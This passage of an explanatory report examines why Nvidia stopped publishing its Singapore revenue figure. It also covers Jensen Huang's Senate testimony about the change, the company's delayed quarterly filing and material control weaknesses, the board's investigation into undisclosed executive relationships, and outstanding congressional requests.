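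A more ordinary motive fits the evidence better, which is that Nvidia wanted to end the scrutiny of its Singapore figure and report a larger American share. The Singapore line had brought two years of awkward questions, letters from Congress and headlines about smuggling, and the footnotes had not stopped them. Sorting revenue by headquarters removed the line and raised the American share from about half to about 70%, which helps a company that needs Washington's permission to sell abroad. Nvidia could have wanted both results and still believed that the new table was more accurate. This is an inference from the published record, and documents showing when Nvidia began planning the change could overturn it.

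The change was proper under the accounting rule, but Huang's description of it to the Senate was wrong. Even if the motive was innocent, investors and officials lost information that Nvidia could easily have kept publishing.

### A late report and a board investigation

The day after the hearing, Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report for the period to 25 October 2026 on time. It usually files on the day it announces its results, which was 17 November. The notice extended the deadline from 4 December to 9 December. Kress had said days earlier that the report was on track, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026), a Reuters report.

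Nvidia had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, meaning flaws that create a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts going unnoticed. The company said its senior managers had failed to set an appropriate "tone at the top" and had not disclosed relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy required. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that the company had also failed to escalate reports made to its internal hotline. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting analyst, said "the material weakness was expected" in *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (MarketWatch, 2026).

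The weaknesses emerged from an investigation that Nvidia's independent directors opened on 8 November. They hired outside lawyers to determine whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had broken US law or company policy. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investigation has since grown to cover possible export-control violations. It also covers other undisclosed relationships, including one between Nvidia's former head of sales, Ajay Puri, and a former sales leader at Super Micro, a server maker that buys from Nvidia. These relationships matter to the board because an executive with a personal tie to a buyer may not judge that buyer's orders impartially.

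Nvidia says the weaknesses did not cause a misstatement in its earlier results. But it has told investors not to rely on its conclusions about its controls in the annual report for FY2026 and the two quarterly reports that followed, or on the opinion on those controls by its auditor, PwC. The warning does not cover the quarterly report of November 2025, in which Nvidia first changed the geographic table, but it does cover the annual report, which repeated that table.

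The table may still be correct, and no published account of the notice connects the weaknesses to how Nvidia classifies its customers. But revenue by country depends on that classification and is harder to verify than total revenue. Anyone using the headquarters figures now has to trust Nvidia's classification without a valid opinion on the controls behind it.

According to the notice, Nvidia is also rechecking whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether any problem would affect its accounts. This bears more directly on Singapore because Nvidia had said that most of the hardware billed to Singapore in early 2024 went to Taiwan and one other place. Nvidia has not said whether any of the shipments it is checking were billed to Singapore.

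Nvidia is also reviewing its disclosures in light of the recent congressional hearings. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that Huang's testimony was a factor in the delay. The review could lead Nvidia to correct what Huang said about the Singapore figures or to publish more about them, but the company has not announced either.

Second Order by TKN cites a Taipei Times report that Taiwan-headquartered customers accounted for $30.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia reported exactly the same amount for the first nine months of FY2026 in its November 2025 filing. Nvidia has yet to file the late report that should contain the table for the October 2026 quarter, so the newspaper probably used the older nine-month total by mistake.

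### What Nvidia still owes Congress

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have asked for answers to separate questions by 14 December 2026. The accounting Huang promised Scott has no published deadline. If it lists sales by customer, billing address and first delivery, it could show how much of the old Singapore figure came from American companies and how much hardware went on to Malaysia. If it gives only country totals, it may add little to what Nvidia published before November 2025. Neither Scott nor Huang said whether the public would see it.

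AsiaOne mentions several federal investigations of Nvidia, but no SEC inquiry into the geographic table. The SEC's staff can also question a company's disclosures by letter, and it releases those letters no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, so a recent exchange might not be public yet.

Huang is due to testify again on 10 December, at a classified hearing of the House Intelligence Committee. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, now the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senator Pete Ricketts has called for Nvidia's directors to be subpoenaed.
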